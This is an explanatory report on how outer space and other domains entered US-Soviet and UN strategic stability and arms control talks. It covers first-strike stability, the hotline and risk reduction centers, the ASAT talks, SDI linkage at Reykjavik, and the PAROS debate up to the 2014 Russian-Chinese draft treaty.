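# Cyber and Outer Space in Strategic Stability Talks: Precedents for Artificial Intelligence

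## What strategic stability talks are, and what it means to add a domain

Strategic stability talks are meetings where nuclear powers try to make nuclear war and nuclear arms races less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union began them in the late 1960s, and Washington and Moscow have continued them since, with long interruptions. China has mostly stayed out. On November 19, 2026, the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

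Strategic stability talks have centered on missiles, bombers and warheads. Since the 1960s, governments have also tried to bring other fields, which diplomats call domains, into these talks or into UN bodies on the same model: first outer space, later cyber operations, and since 2023 artificial intelligence. The case for including satellites or computer networks in nuclear negotiations rests on an argument about which side would strike first.

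### The pressure to fire first

Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles in concrete silos and know where the other's silos are. Every missile carries three warheads, and each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If A fires first, it needs only 34 missiles to send one warhead to each of B's silos. A would then have 66 missiles left, and B would have about ten. B would have the same advantage if it fired first.

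In quiet times neither side acts on this advantage, since even ten missiles could wreck thirty cities. But in a bad enough crisis, A's leaders may conclude that war is coming whatever they do. They would then have to choose between striking first, which would leave them with 66 missiles against B's ten, and waiting and being struck first, which would leave them with ten against 66. B's leaders can guess that A's leaders are thinking this way, so each side has a reason to fire only because the other might fire first.

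If each missile carries a single warhead, A has to fire all 100 of its missiles at B's silos, leaving A with none and B with ten. If the missiles are instead in submarines that nobody can find, neither country can target them. In either case, both countries can wait rather than strike first.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out this logic in 1960 and called it the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), he recalled that the word "stable" came from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. Counterintuitively, the theory implies that each side gains from the safety of its enemy's weapons. Schelling also recalled senators asking Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, why he was pleased that the Soviets were making their missiles harder to destroy. McNamara answered that Soviet leaders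 could not think of attacking unless they believed their own forces were vulnerable.

Washington and Moscow set out the idea in June 1990, in their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*. They promised to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and put offensive and defensive weapons into "an appropriate relationship". Defenses matter because a missile shield too weak to stop 100 missiles may still stop the ten that survive a first strike, which favors whoever fires first. The two governments also agreed to aim for fewer warheads on each missile, the change that calmed A and B. They listed "unexpected technological breakthrough" among the possible causes of nuclear war, along with accident, miscalculation and terrorism.

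Analysts usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability, in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability, in which no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear force. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, starts from this pair and notes how closely it follows the 1990 statement. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that the same fear of a first strike undermines both, on different timescales. A government with that fear can fire within minutes. Within hours it can raise the alert and disperse its bombers and mobile missiles. Within months it can move weapons it already has, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that the Americans had studied a first strike the previous summer. Over years it can build more weapons,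 which its neighbors may well see as preparation to attack.

Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse objected to stability theory in 1988, arguing that countries go to war over politics and rarely because they have misread another country's missile silos. Acton agrees, but replies that the theory describes one path to nuclear war, which opens once relations have already collapsed for some other reason. That seems right, and it also limits what the talks can achieve, since they can remove a reason to strike first without resolving the political dispute.

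A bigger practical problem is that governments use the phrase loosely. Some officials mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, and some mean peaceful relations in general. Acton likens Russian usage to "diplomatic spackling paste", and he reports that much Chinese writing doubts whether the concept fits two countries as unequal as China and the United States. The choice of definition matters for space and cyber because, under the narrow one, a government that wants to add a subject to the agenda has to show how it bears on a first strike, while almost any subject qualifies under the widest.

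### Where satellites and computers come in

B's surviving missiles are useful only if B's leaders learn of an attack and can send the order to launch them. Warning comes from satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles afterward. The U.S. military treats this warning as part of nuclear command and control, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*. Acton therefore counts a threat to a country's ability to operate its nuclear forces as a threat to stability, even if the forces are safe.

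If one of B's warning satellites goes silent during a crisis, B's officers may be unable to tell whether a part failed, debris hit it, or A attacked it to blind them, as A would do before a first strike. An intruder in a command computer creates even worse doubt, because code planted to read messages can look much like code planted to block them. In either case, B becomes less confident that it can wait, even though it has lost no missiles.

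A malfunction can cause a false alarm without any attacker. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In 1995, Russian crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) recounts both episodes and adds that Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the rocket beforehand, but the message never reached the Defense Ministry.

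### The tools

The most demanding tool is a treaty that limits weapons and lets each side check the other. According to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), New START, the 2010 U.S.–Russian treaty, capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700 a side. The value of a cap depends largely on whether each side can count the other's weapons. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union named three ways to do this: each country's own satellites and sensors ("national technical means"), cooperative measures, and on-site inspections. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without any nuclear arms control treaty between them for the first time since 1972.

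Confidence-building measures make behavior easier to interpret without limiting any weapons. The most famous is the hotline, a direct link between the leaderships in Washington and Moscow. Both governments had proposed such a link in 1962, but Moscow would not separate it from a plan for general disarmament. After the Cuban missile crisis, they reached an agreement by June 1963. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* calls it the first between the two to give concrete recognition to the dangers of nuclear weapons systems. The *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* provided for teletype machines, rather than the red telephone shown in films, and a telegraph cable running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used the link to prevent misunderstanding of their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The link was used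 again during the war of 1973.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) manage the daily exchange of notices that other agreements require. A group led by U.S. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed the centers in 1983 as places to discuss nuclear doctrine, handle incidents of nuclear terrorism, and exchange information. In September 1987, the U.S. and Soviet governments agreed to a narrower version, with one office in the State Department and another in the Soviet Defense Ministry, both open around the clock to pass on these notices. U.S. commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports suggesting that the Soviet delegation was responsible, because it wanted the centers limited to nuclear matters.

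The line's narrow scope may have helped keep it working. Operators test it every two hours, and in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the U.S. center still sent 1,182 New START notices and received 891. Traffic collapsed only after Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, reported that officials expected Moscow to send less than a tenth of its 2019 volume, nearly all of it about missile launches.

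UN bodies work differently, and their rules of procedure have decided many outcomes. The Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva has 65 member states and exists to negotiate treaties. Its members need consensus on both the text of a treaty and each year's program of work, so one government can stop a negotiation before it starts. States can get around a block by taking a text to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty that the CD had spent more than two years negotiating. Australia then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it, though India has never signed it.

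The UN General Assembly creates a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) by resolution, typically with 15 to 25 government-appointed experts. They meet in private over a year or two and can issue a substantive report only if all of them accept it. An open-ended working group (OEWG) is open to any member state and usually works by consensus too, so its larger membership makes it slower to agree on anything specific. Both kinds of group produce nonbinding recommendations, which the Assembly may endorse.

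### One missile test, step by step

Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have owed each other notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* gives the terms, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's *NRRC Watch Center* describes the office routine. For an American test from California out over the Pacific, it goes roughly like this:

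1. The agency responsible drafts a notice in a fixed format, with the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the missile's payload will come down. It can draw that area as large as it likes. (For a launch from a submarine it need only name a sea, or a quarter of an ocean.)
2. A watch officer at the State Department checks the draft against the format and the agreement, and other staff review it.
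3. The center transmits it to Moscow, in English, at least 24 hours before the planned date.
4. The Russian center translates it and passes it on to the offices that need it. Agreed wording makes this quick, and computers can do some of it.
5. The notice stays valid for four days. If the launch slips within that time, or the Americans cancel it, they owe no further message.
6. The missile flies, and the Russian warning crews see a launch they were expecting.

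This process is valuable mostly because no minister has to make or take a phone call. Norway sent notice of its 1995 rocket launch through a different channel, and the warning got lost between two ministries.

China has no such arrangement with the United States. It reportedly gave Washington little warning of a submarine missile test on July 6, 2026. The following month, the United States and 40 other governments called at a meeting of the CD for at least 24 hours' notice of all long-range missile and space launches (*Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026, published by Finland's Foreign Ministry). Governments can read out a statement in the CD without other members' consent, but they need that consent for the CD to negotiate on it.

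### Three ways to add a domain

Launch notices also show how much depends on the way a new subject enters the talks. Ronald Reagan proposed notice of all such launches in 1982. Soviet negotiators refused to settle confidence-building measures apart from a final treaty on strategic arms, so the proposal stayed in the draft of that treaty, START, for years. In May 1988 the Americans suggested taking it out. According to a White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets agreed on May 29 and handed over a draft very similar to the American one, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement on May 31. START was not signed until 1991.

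Linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. It gives a government bargaining power to get something its rival would not concede alone, but it also lets a dispute over the larger subject block progress on the smaller one. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to share missile warning data at a joint center in Moscow and to announce many more launches, including those of space rockets. The center never opened. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, attribute this partly to disputes over funding, liability and tax, but also to missile defense. They say Russia would not carry out the wider launch notices while American missile defenses in Europe went ahead.

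A parallel track keeps the new subject close to the nuclear talks without making either depend on the other. In 1971 the delegations to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) set up side groups on nuclear accidents and on modernizing the hotline. Both groups produced agreements that September, eight months before the first limits on missiles. One agreement already touched on space and electronics by requiring each side to immediately report interference with its missile warning systems. However, parallel tracks tend to produce modest results because negotiators have little to trade.

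The easiest way to add a domain is to send new kinds of messages over an existing communication link. The U.S. Nuclear Risk Reduction Center began handling notices about conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and about chemical weapons in 1997, and in 2013 it began exchanging cyber notices with Russia. The staff and the link were already in place, and officials were used to working with them. But the link doesn't restrict what governments do, and it carries only the messages they choose to send.

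Five questions help compare such different arrangements: what each one covered, whether each side could observe the other's compliance, whether it was tied to nuclear limits, whether it survived the next break in political relations, and whether anyone used it when it was needed.

The 1988 agreement does well on the first four. It covers two kinds of missile and leaves out cruise missiles. A launch without notice would show up on the other side's warning satellites. The agreement is not tied to any cap on weapons, and it has outlived New START. Alberque and colleagues infer continued compliance from the lack of accusations. In August 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry confirmed that Moscow still exchanges the notices with Washington, according to a report by the state outlet RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

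It is harder to judge how useful the centers are in an emergency. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centers have lowered the risk of war by misunderstanding, but admit that there is little public evidence to prove it. Their best example is September 11, 2001, when the Pentagon's own link to Moscow was down and the State Department used its center to tell the Russians that American forces had gone on higher alert and that the move was not directed at them. But countries don't always use such links. The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a hotline since 1971, yet when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it did not use its hotlines and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference.

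## Satellites and space weapons in US–Soviet nuclear agreements, 1967–1991

Between 1967 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted five rules on satellites, space weapons or military electronics. Four of them are part of agreements about nuclear accidents, missile defense or encounters between armed forces. In the same years the two governments twice tried and failed to negotiate limits on weapons that could attack satellites, or attack missiles from orbit. The second attempt also delayed cuts in nuclear missiles.

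### Rules that both sides accepted

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty contains its arms control provisions. It bans states from putting objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*. A State Department summary, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, adds that the article bans military bases, weapons tests and maneuvers on the Moon. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the treaty still allows nuclear missiles to cross space on their way to a target. *ASAT Arms Control*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1985), found that it also permits conventional weapons in orbit, antisatellite weapons on the ground, and even nuclear-armed interceptors that climb straight to their targets without entering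 orbit. The United States had such interceptors on Johnston Island in the Pacific when it signed the treaty and kept them there until 1970.

The 1971 accidents agreement requires each side to tell the other about interference with its own missile warning systems or the communications that serve them. In effect, a government that suspects an attack on its warning satellites has to raise the matter before acting on the suspicion. The agreement doesn't forbid the interference or limit the weapons that could cause it. It was still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

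Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) in Moscow in 1972. Article XII added two more rules. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification and not to deliberately conceal its forces from them. Both governments understood the phrase "national technical means" to include reconnaissance satellites, though neither wanted to say so in the text. Both needed satellites to count each other's missiles, so both had a reason to leave satellites alone.

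The Office of Technology Assessment noted that this protection covers only satellites that check compliance with the agreements, and that either side may still build weapons able to destroy them. Jamming is a particular problem because it leaves no wreckage. In the 1980s, *Violating SALT*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, accused Moscow of electronically interfering with satellites that watched its missile tests. Later missile treaties, the last of which was New START, included the same protection.

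Article V of the ABM Treaty forbids each side to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither side could have built a space-based defense in 1972, so a ban on one was easy to accept. The ban left a gap, however, because Article II defines a missile defense system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. A laser in orbit is none of these. An attached text, Agreed Statement D, provided for discussions if either side invented systems based on "other physical principles". In its account of the treaty, the U.S. State Department took the usual view that Article V prohibited developing and testing any space-based system, as well as deploying one. That reading went largely unchallenged for thirteen years.

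The last of the five rules is the closest Cold War arms control came to a rule about cyber operations. In June 1989 the two countries' military chiefs signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, covering matters such as stray border crossings and the use of lasers. The text, in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), also requires each side to prevent interference with the other's command and control networks if that interference could harm people or damage equipment. It defines interference as anything that hampers, interrupts or limits the systems that carry signals and information for controlling forces. An intrusion into a command computer could meet that definition.

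However, the rule applies only in peacetime and only when the two forces are operating near each other, so it would not cover a hacker working from another continent. The definition of "aircraft" excludes spacecraft. A unit that detects interference may tell the other side's unit, which must stop if it finds it is the cause. A joint commission was to meet every year to review compliance. Russia Matters listed this agreement, too, as in force in 2020.

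These five rules have lasted fairly well, but they are weak evidence that space fits easily into nuclear diplomacy, because neither government had to dismantle a weapon or abandon a program it was pursuing. Negotiations became much harder once one side had a weapon and the other wanted to limit it.

### The antisatellite talks of 1978–79

The Soviet Union tested an antisatellite weapon from 1968 to 1971 and resumed testing in 1976. The interceptor went into orbit, approached its target within an hour or two and exploded, spraying the target with pellets. It threatened American reconnaissance satellites in low orbits but could not reach the warning satellites at 36,000 kilometers. An attack would have deprived the United States of photographs but not of its main warning of a missile launch, so the weapon was less useful for covering a first strike than its reputation suggested.

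President Jimmy Carter responded in March 1977 by announcing that he had suggested to Moscow that both sides give up arming satellites and destroying observation satellites. Also in response, the Pentagon said that month that it was speeding up its military space programs. US and Soviet delegations met for nine days in Helsinki in June 1978, then in Bern in January and February 1979, and in Vienna from April to June.

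The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about which satellites to protect. Moscow did not want the agreement to cover Chinese satellites or those of America's allies. It also wanted limits on the American Space Shuttle, then in development, because a craft built to retrieve satellites could seize another country's. State Department historians name this demand and the problem of defining an antisatellite capability as main obstacles. New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* adds that the Soviet Union was secretly developing its own shuttle at the time.

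By May 1979 the hardest dispute was over a clause on "hostile acts". The Soviet delegation wanted an exception to the ban, so that a state could damage, destroy or move a satellite being used against it. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* (1979) records the argument in detail in its account of a private meeting on May 4.

Oleg Khlestov, the Soviet negotiator, began with the right of self-defense, which both sides accepted. If a satellite did something "pernicious", he said, a state might have minutes or hours to stop it. The American remedy was to consult, amend the agreement or, as a last resort, withdraw, but withdrawal would take weeks or months. Since the ban was supposed to list every effective way of disabling a satellite, a state that complied would have no good defense left.

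Robert Buchheim, leading the American side, answered that the ban should cover only physically damaging satellites, destroying them or changing their paths, and not the many other ways to frustrate a satellite's mission. When Khlestov asked for an example of these other ways, Buchheim told him to ask his own experts. Jamming is the obvious candidate, and the Americans evidently wanted to keep it legal. Buchheim added that he could not take seriously a threat that would suddenly "devour the whole city of Cleveland with one bite", because the United States would see the Soviet Union building such a thing and would raise it beforehand.

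His colleague General Bradburn made what seems to me the decisive point against the clause.

An agreement that let each side decide for itself when a satellite had become hostile would not restrict either of them.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance repeated the objection to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on May 17. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1979), Vance said the clause would make the agreement "hollow". But he also reported progress on suspending tests and on which satellites to cover, and the delegations had begun a joint draft. The National Reconnaissance Office's *ASAT Treaty* (1979), a memo of June 13, records that Vance urged Carter to pursue a treaty that included a test ban.

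The Soviet Union had a working interceptor, while the United States had a potentially better one that it had not yet tested. A short pause in testing suited Washington, which could keep developing its interceptor on the ground, but a permanent ban might have left it behind for good. Wilson (1979) reported in the *Washington Post* that Moscow had held off testing for almost a year, but that some Pentagon and CIA specialists saw no symmetry between the two sides' positions. The Russian historians Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, judge that American diplomats had to win concessions while offering nothing equivalent. The American and Russian accounts agree on this imbalance, and it probably mattered more than the hostile acts clause, which a few more rounds of talks might have settled.

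Further rounds of the antisatellite talks never took place. The Vienna session ended in mid-June, and on June 18 Carter and Brezhnev promised in the *Vienna Summit Meeting Joint U.S.-U.S.S.R. Communiqué* (1979) to keep "actively searching" for an agreement. They also signed SALT II, a treaty capping missiles and bombers. Yungblud and Zboyev write that the antisatellite talks then paused while both sides waited for the U.S. Senate to approve SALT II. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration. Moscow resumed antisatellite tests in April 1980. The antisatellite talks had stopped along with SALT II's ratification, although neither side had formally made one agreement depend on the other. Vance had, however, told Dobrynin in October 1977 that the antisatellite question would bear significantly on SALT's ratification, according to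 the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1977).

### Missile defense and the Nuclear and Space Talks

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for research into defenses that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them for use in orbit. Moscow feared that these defenses would weaken its nuclear deterrent. *The History of PAROS* (Reitmann, 2025) also traces this concern through Soviet proposals at the UN in those years.

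At first, Washington tied talks on space to talks on nuclear missiles. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Europe. In June 1984 the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, proposed talks on space alone. The White House first replied that the talks would have to include nuclear missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks*. Washington then offered to meet without preconditions, but the two sides could not agree on an agenda.

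In January 1985 the foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, settled on a single negotiation with three groups, covering strategic arms (long-range missiles and bombers), intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), and defense and space. They agreed that the two sides would consider and resolve all these questions "in their interrelationship". The Nuclear and Space Talks opened in Geneva on March 12.

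The talks could start because each side could interpret that phrase in its own way. Soviet negotiators took it to mean that they would cut missiles only if the United States accepted a ban on "space-strike arms", which included antisatellite weapons and space-based missile defenses. American negotiators wanted any group that reached agreement to be able to go ahead without waiting for the others. In the space group, they proposed discussing a gradual shift from reliance on missiles to reliance on defenses, the outcome Moscow wanted to prevent.

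In October 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a broader reading of the ABM Treaty. Its lawyers argued that the bans in Article V applied only to the kinds of equipment listed in Article II, and that Agreed Statement D let both sides develop and test newer kinds in space. After protests from Congress and allies, Shultz said the administration considered the broad reading justified but would keep SDI within the narrow one. The United States, in turn, objected to a large radar the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, because Article VI allowed new early warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outward.

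### Reykjavik

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985, met in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. Their advisers worked through the night and agreed to limit each side's strategic forces to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. The leaders then agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to limit each side to 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. Gorbachev presented all of this as one package that also covered space.

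Both sides were willing to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, but they differed over what the United States could test during that time. The Soviet text confined research and testing on the space components of missile defenses to laboratories and prohibited testing them in space. Reagan wanted to be free to do whatever the treaty permitted during the ten years and to deploy defenses afterward. By the last session the two leaders were discussing eliminating all ballistic missiles, and even all nuclear weapons, but they still could not agree on where the United States could test these components.

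Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and he offered to share the technology. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not share even dairy equipment. He also said he could not go home having agreed to deep cuts while the Americans took the arms race into space. The meeting ended without an agreement.

The dispute concerned tests that were mostly years away. In April 1987 an expert panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research to tell whether lasers and particle beams would work as missile defenses. Confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years might therefore have slowed work on these weapons fairly little, though it would have hurt work on interceptors, which was further along. By the same reasoning, Moscow was holding up real cuts to stop weapons that might never work. Neither leader knew this at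 the time, and both had political reasons to treat SDI as more advanced than it was.

### How Moscow dropped its condition

The Soviet condition loosened, tightened again, and then came off one group of missiles at a time.

| Date | Intermediate-range missiles | Strategic missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Tied to limits on space weapons | Tied to limits on space weapons |
| October 1985 | Gorbachev says a separate agreement is possible | Still tied |
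| October 1986 | Tied again, as part of the Reykjavik package | Still tied |
| February 1987 | Untied | Still tied |
| September 1989 | Treaty already in force | Untied, with a right to leave if Washington breaks the ABM Treaty |

In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that SDI would be a "Maginot line in space", expensive and easy to defeat, so the Soviet Union could cut its missiles without waiting for the Americans to stop the program. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, argued in a memo that linking missile cuts to limits on SDI restricted Moscow's own options. On February 28 Gorbachev dropped this link and offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on December 8. It required both countries to eliminate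 all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

At the same summit, they used ambiguous wording to avoid settling the dispute about space. They told their negotiators to draft an agreement to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" while carrying out the testing that it permitted. The two sides disagreed about which tests it permitted, so each could claim that the wording supported its position. The space group never produced a treaty.

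In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming and dropped the Soviet demand that a space agreement come before a strategic arms treaty. He also promised to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, and in October he publicly admitted that it had violated the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START on July 31, 1991, with the limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers that US and Soviet advisers had worked out overnight in Reykjavik.

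### Did linkage block agreement?

The usual lesson, that tying missiles to space defenses blocked agreement until Moscow gave up the tie, fits the INF Treaty better than START. The two sides had the outline of an INF agreement at Reykjavik, failed to conclude it because of SDI, and signed a treaty less than ten months after Gorbachev separated the subjects. After Shevardnadze removed the condition for START, negotiators still needed 22 months to settle questions such as how to count cruise missiles and how to inspect mobile ones. Linkage also can't explain the earlier failures. The INF talks collapsed in 1983 over American deployments in Europe, and the antisatellite talks lapsed without any formal tie to SALT.

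Defenders of SDI reply that without it there would have been little to link, because Moscow would have had less reason to bargain. Their best evidence comes from 1984, when Moscow asked for talks about space and then returned to the missile talks. Soviet leaders had said they would not return while the new American missiles stayed in Europe, but the missiles were still there when they did. In the autumn of 1985 Moscow proposed halving strategic weapons, a much deeper cut than it had offered before SDI, and asked for limits on space weapons in return. According to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev warned colleagues a week before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union would lose a new stage of the arms race.

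This argument explains the opening of the talks better than their results. Reagan never traded SDI for anything, and Moscow eventually signed both treaties without getting new limits on it. The ban on intermediate-range missiles was also close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, more than a year before he announced SDI. Pavel Podvig, a Russian arms control researcher who studied Soviet documents on the program, concluded in 2017 that SDI was not decisive in advancing the negotiations and had seriously complicated them. He found that Soviet planners soon turned to improved missiles and antisatellite weapons, which were cheaper than building a matching shield. Once they had that response, they had less need to make limits on SDI a condition for signing. Gorbachev also wanted cuts for reasons that had little to do with space, including a weak economy and a wish for better relations with the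 West.

SDI probably helped bring Moscow back to Geneva, but the Soviet insistence on linking missile cuts to limits on SDI probably then delayed agreement there. Linkage might have worked as a bargain if Reagan had been willing to accept such limits. Some of his officials hoped to trade them for large missile cuts, but the president wanted the defenses themselves. Because he would never meet the Soviet condition, it gave Moscow no leverage, however important the subject.

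Moscow kept a weaker form of the condition. In June 1991, shortly before signing START, the Soviet government declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could justify its own withdrawal from START. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, ending the ban on space-based missile defenses. This removed a legal barrier to the space interceptors in Golden Dome, the missile shield that Washington announced in 2025. Russia stayed in START, but the day after the American withdrawal it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force.

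## The UN debate on a space arms race and the definition of a space weapon, 1981–2014

In 1981 the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions asking the Conference on Disarmament (CD) to negotiate about weapons in space. The Soviet-led resolution called for a treaty against stationing "weapons of any kind" there, based on a draft Moscow had just submitted. The other, led by a group of Western countries, called for an "effective and verifiable agreement" focused on antisatellite weapons. Each side sought to restrict the weapon it feared from the other. Western governments feared the Soviet antisatellite interceptor, and Moscow, as Reitmann recounts, feared American missile defenses in orbit.

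In 1982 a group of nonaligned countries sponsored their own resolution on the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS). The Assembly has voted on a version of it every year since, though later versions dropped the explicit request to negotiate a treaty. In 1983 the Soviet Union offered a second draft treaty, which also banned the use of force in space and from space against targets on Earth. This partly addressed the Western concern, since an attack on a satellite is a use of force.

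CD members argued for three years over whether to negotiate or only hold discussions. In 1985, the year the Nuclear and Space Talks opened, they set up an ad hoc committee on PAROS and told it to start with general discussion. The committee met until 1994 but never moved beyond that stage. *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space*, a guide to the debate from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists proposals to build on three existing treaties and others for new bans on stationing weapons in space and on using force there. Western delegations answered that there was no arms race in space and that existing law was adequate. When the committee stopped meeting, delegations still did not agree that an arms race was looming.

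The end of the Cold War helped produce START but did little for this committee. One likely reason is that the START negotiators had thousands of existing warheads to cut, while the committee was trying to prevent weapons that mostly did not exist yet. Governments that doubted such weapons would ever exist saw no reason to hurry.

### How the consensus rule froze the subject

The committee lapsed in 1995 because CD members had tied its renewal to a program of work for the whole conference, which needs consensus. The program had to cover four main subjects: nuclear disarmament, a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in nuclear bombs), space, and promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. Governments rank these subjects differently, so they have usually treated them as a package. A government that wants talks on space can therefore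 block talks on fissile material until it gets them, while one that dislikes the fissile material treaty can block the whole package, including talks on space.

China used the first tactic from the late 1990s, when it would accept negotiations on fissile material only alongside negotiations on space. The United States was willing to negotiate on fissile material but not on space. China dropped its demand in 2003, but the members still could not agree on a program. In July 2008 Russia, which called space its main priority in the CD, told the other members that official work on its draft space treaty could not start until they adopted a program that also opened fissile material negotiations, according to a meeting summary by the UN office in Geneva (UN Geneva, 2008).

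In May 2009 the members adopted a program by consensus, and then Pakistan used the second tactic. *Delegations seek clarification of Pakistan position* (Baeidi, 2009) records its ambassador's explanation that Pakistan had joined the consensus to get progress on all four subjects and expected to see it when the program was carried out. Pakistan's main objection was to the fissile material treaty, which it feared would leave India with a permanently larger stock, but the dispute also denied Russia its chance of formal talks on space. That August, France complained that one country had ended hopes of starting work, and Russia called for a rapid start (UN Geneva, 2009).

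Five years later, Egypt told the CD that the stalemate had lasted 18 years. Egypt ranked nuclear disarmament as its first priority, fissile material second and space third, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Public Plenary* (2014).

The consensus rule explains why the members never negotiated, but they might not have produced a useful treaty even without it. The United States also opposed negotiating on space, and a ban on space weapons would have achieved little without the leading space power.

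### The Russian-Chinese draft treaty

In June 2002, the month the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia, China and five other countries submitted an outline of a new treaty to the CD. On February 12, 2008, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, presented a full text on behalf of Russia and China. The draft is usually called the PPWT, from its title about preventing the placement of weapons in outer space. *The 2008 Russia / China Proposal for a Treaty to Ban Weapons* (Freeland, 2008) quotes Lavrov's warning that one country's weapons in space would "inevitably result in a chain reaction".

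Under Article II, the core of the draft, governments that joined would promise not to put objects carrying any kind of weapon into orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. They would also promise not to use or threaten force against objects in space, and not to help anyone else do these things. The ban on placing weapons is capability-based, meaning it prohibits a type of equipment whether or not anyone uses it. The ban on force is behavior-based, meaning it applies to what governments do, whatever equipment they use.

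How much the treaty would prohibit therefore depends on its definitions. A weapon is "placed" in space if it completes at least one orbit, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays in space permanently. A missile that climbs into space and falls back without entering orbit does not count. The other definitions changed in the revised text that the Russian and Chinese ambassadors sent to the CD in *Letter dated 10 June 2014* (Borodavkin and Wu, 2014).

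| | 2008 draft | 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon in outer space | A device in space "specially produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, on Earth or in the air, or to harm people or the biosphere | Much the same, but without "specially", and part of a satellite can count as a weapon |
| Use of force | Any "hostile actions" against space objects, including temporary disruption or a deliberate change of orbit | Any action "intended to inflict damage" on another state's space object |
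| Objects protected from force | All space objects | Those of states that join the treaty |
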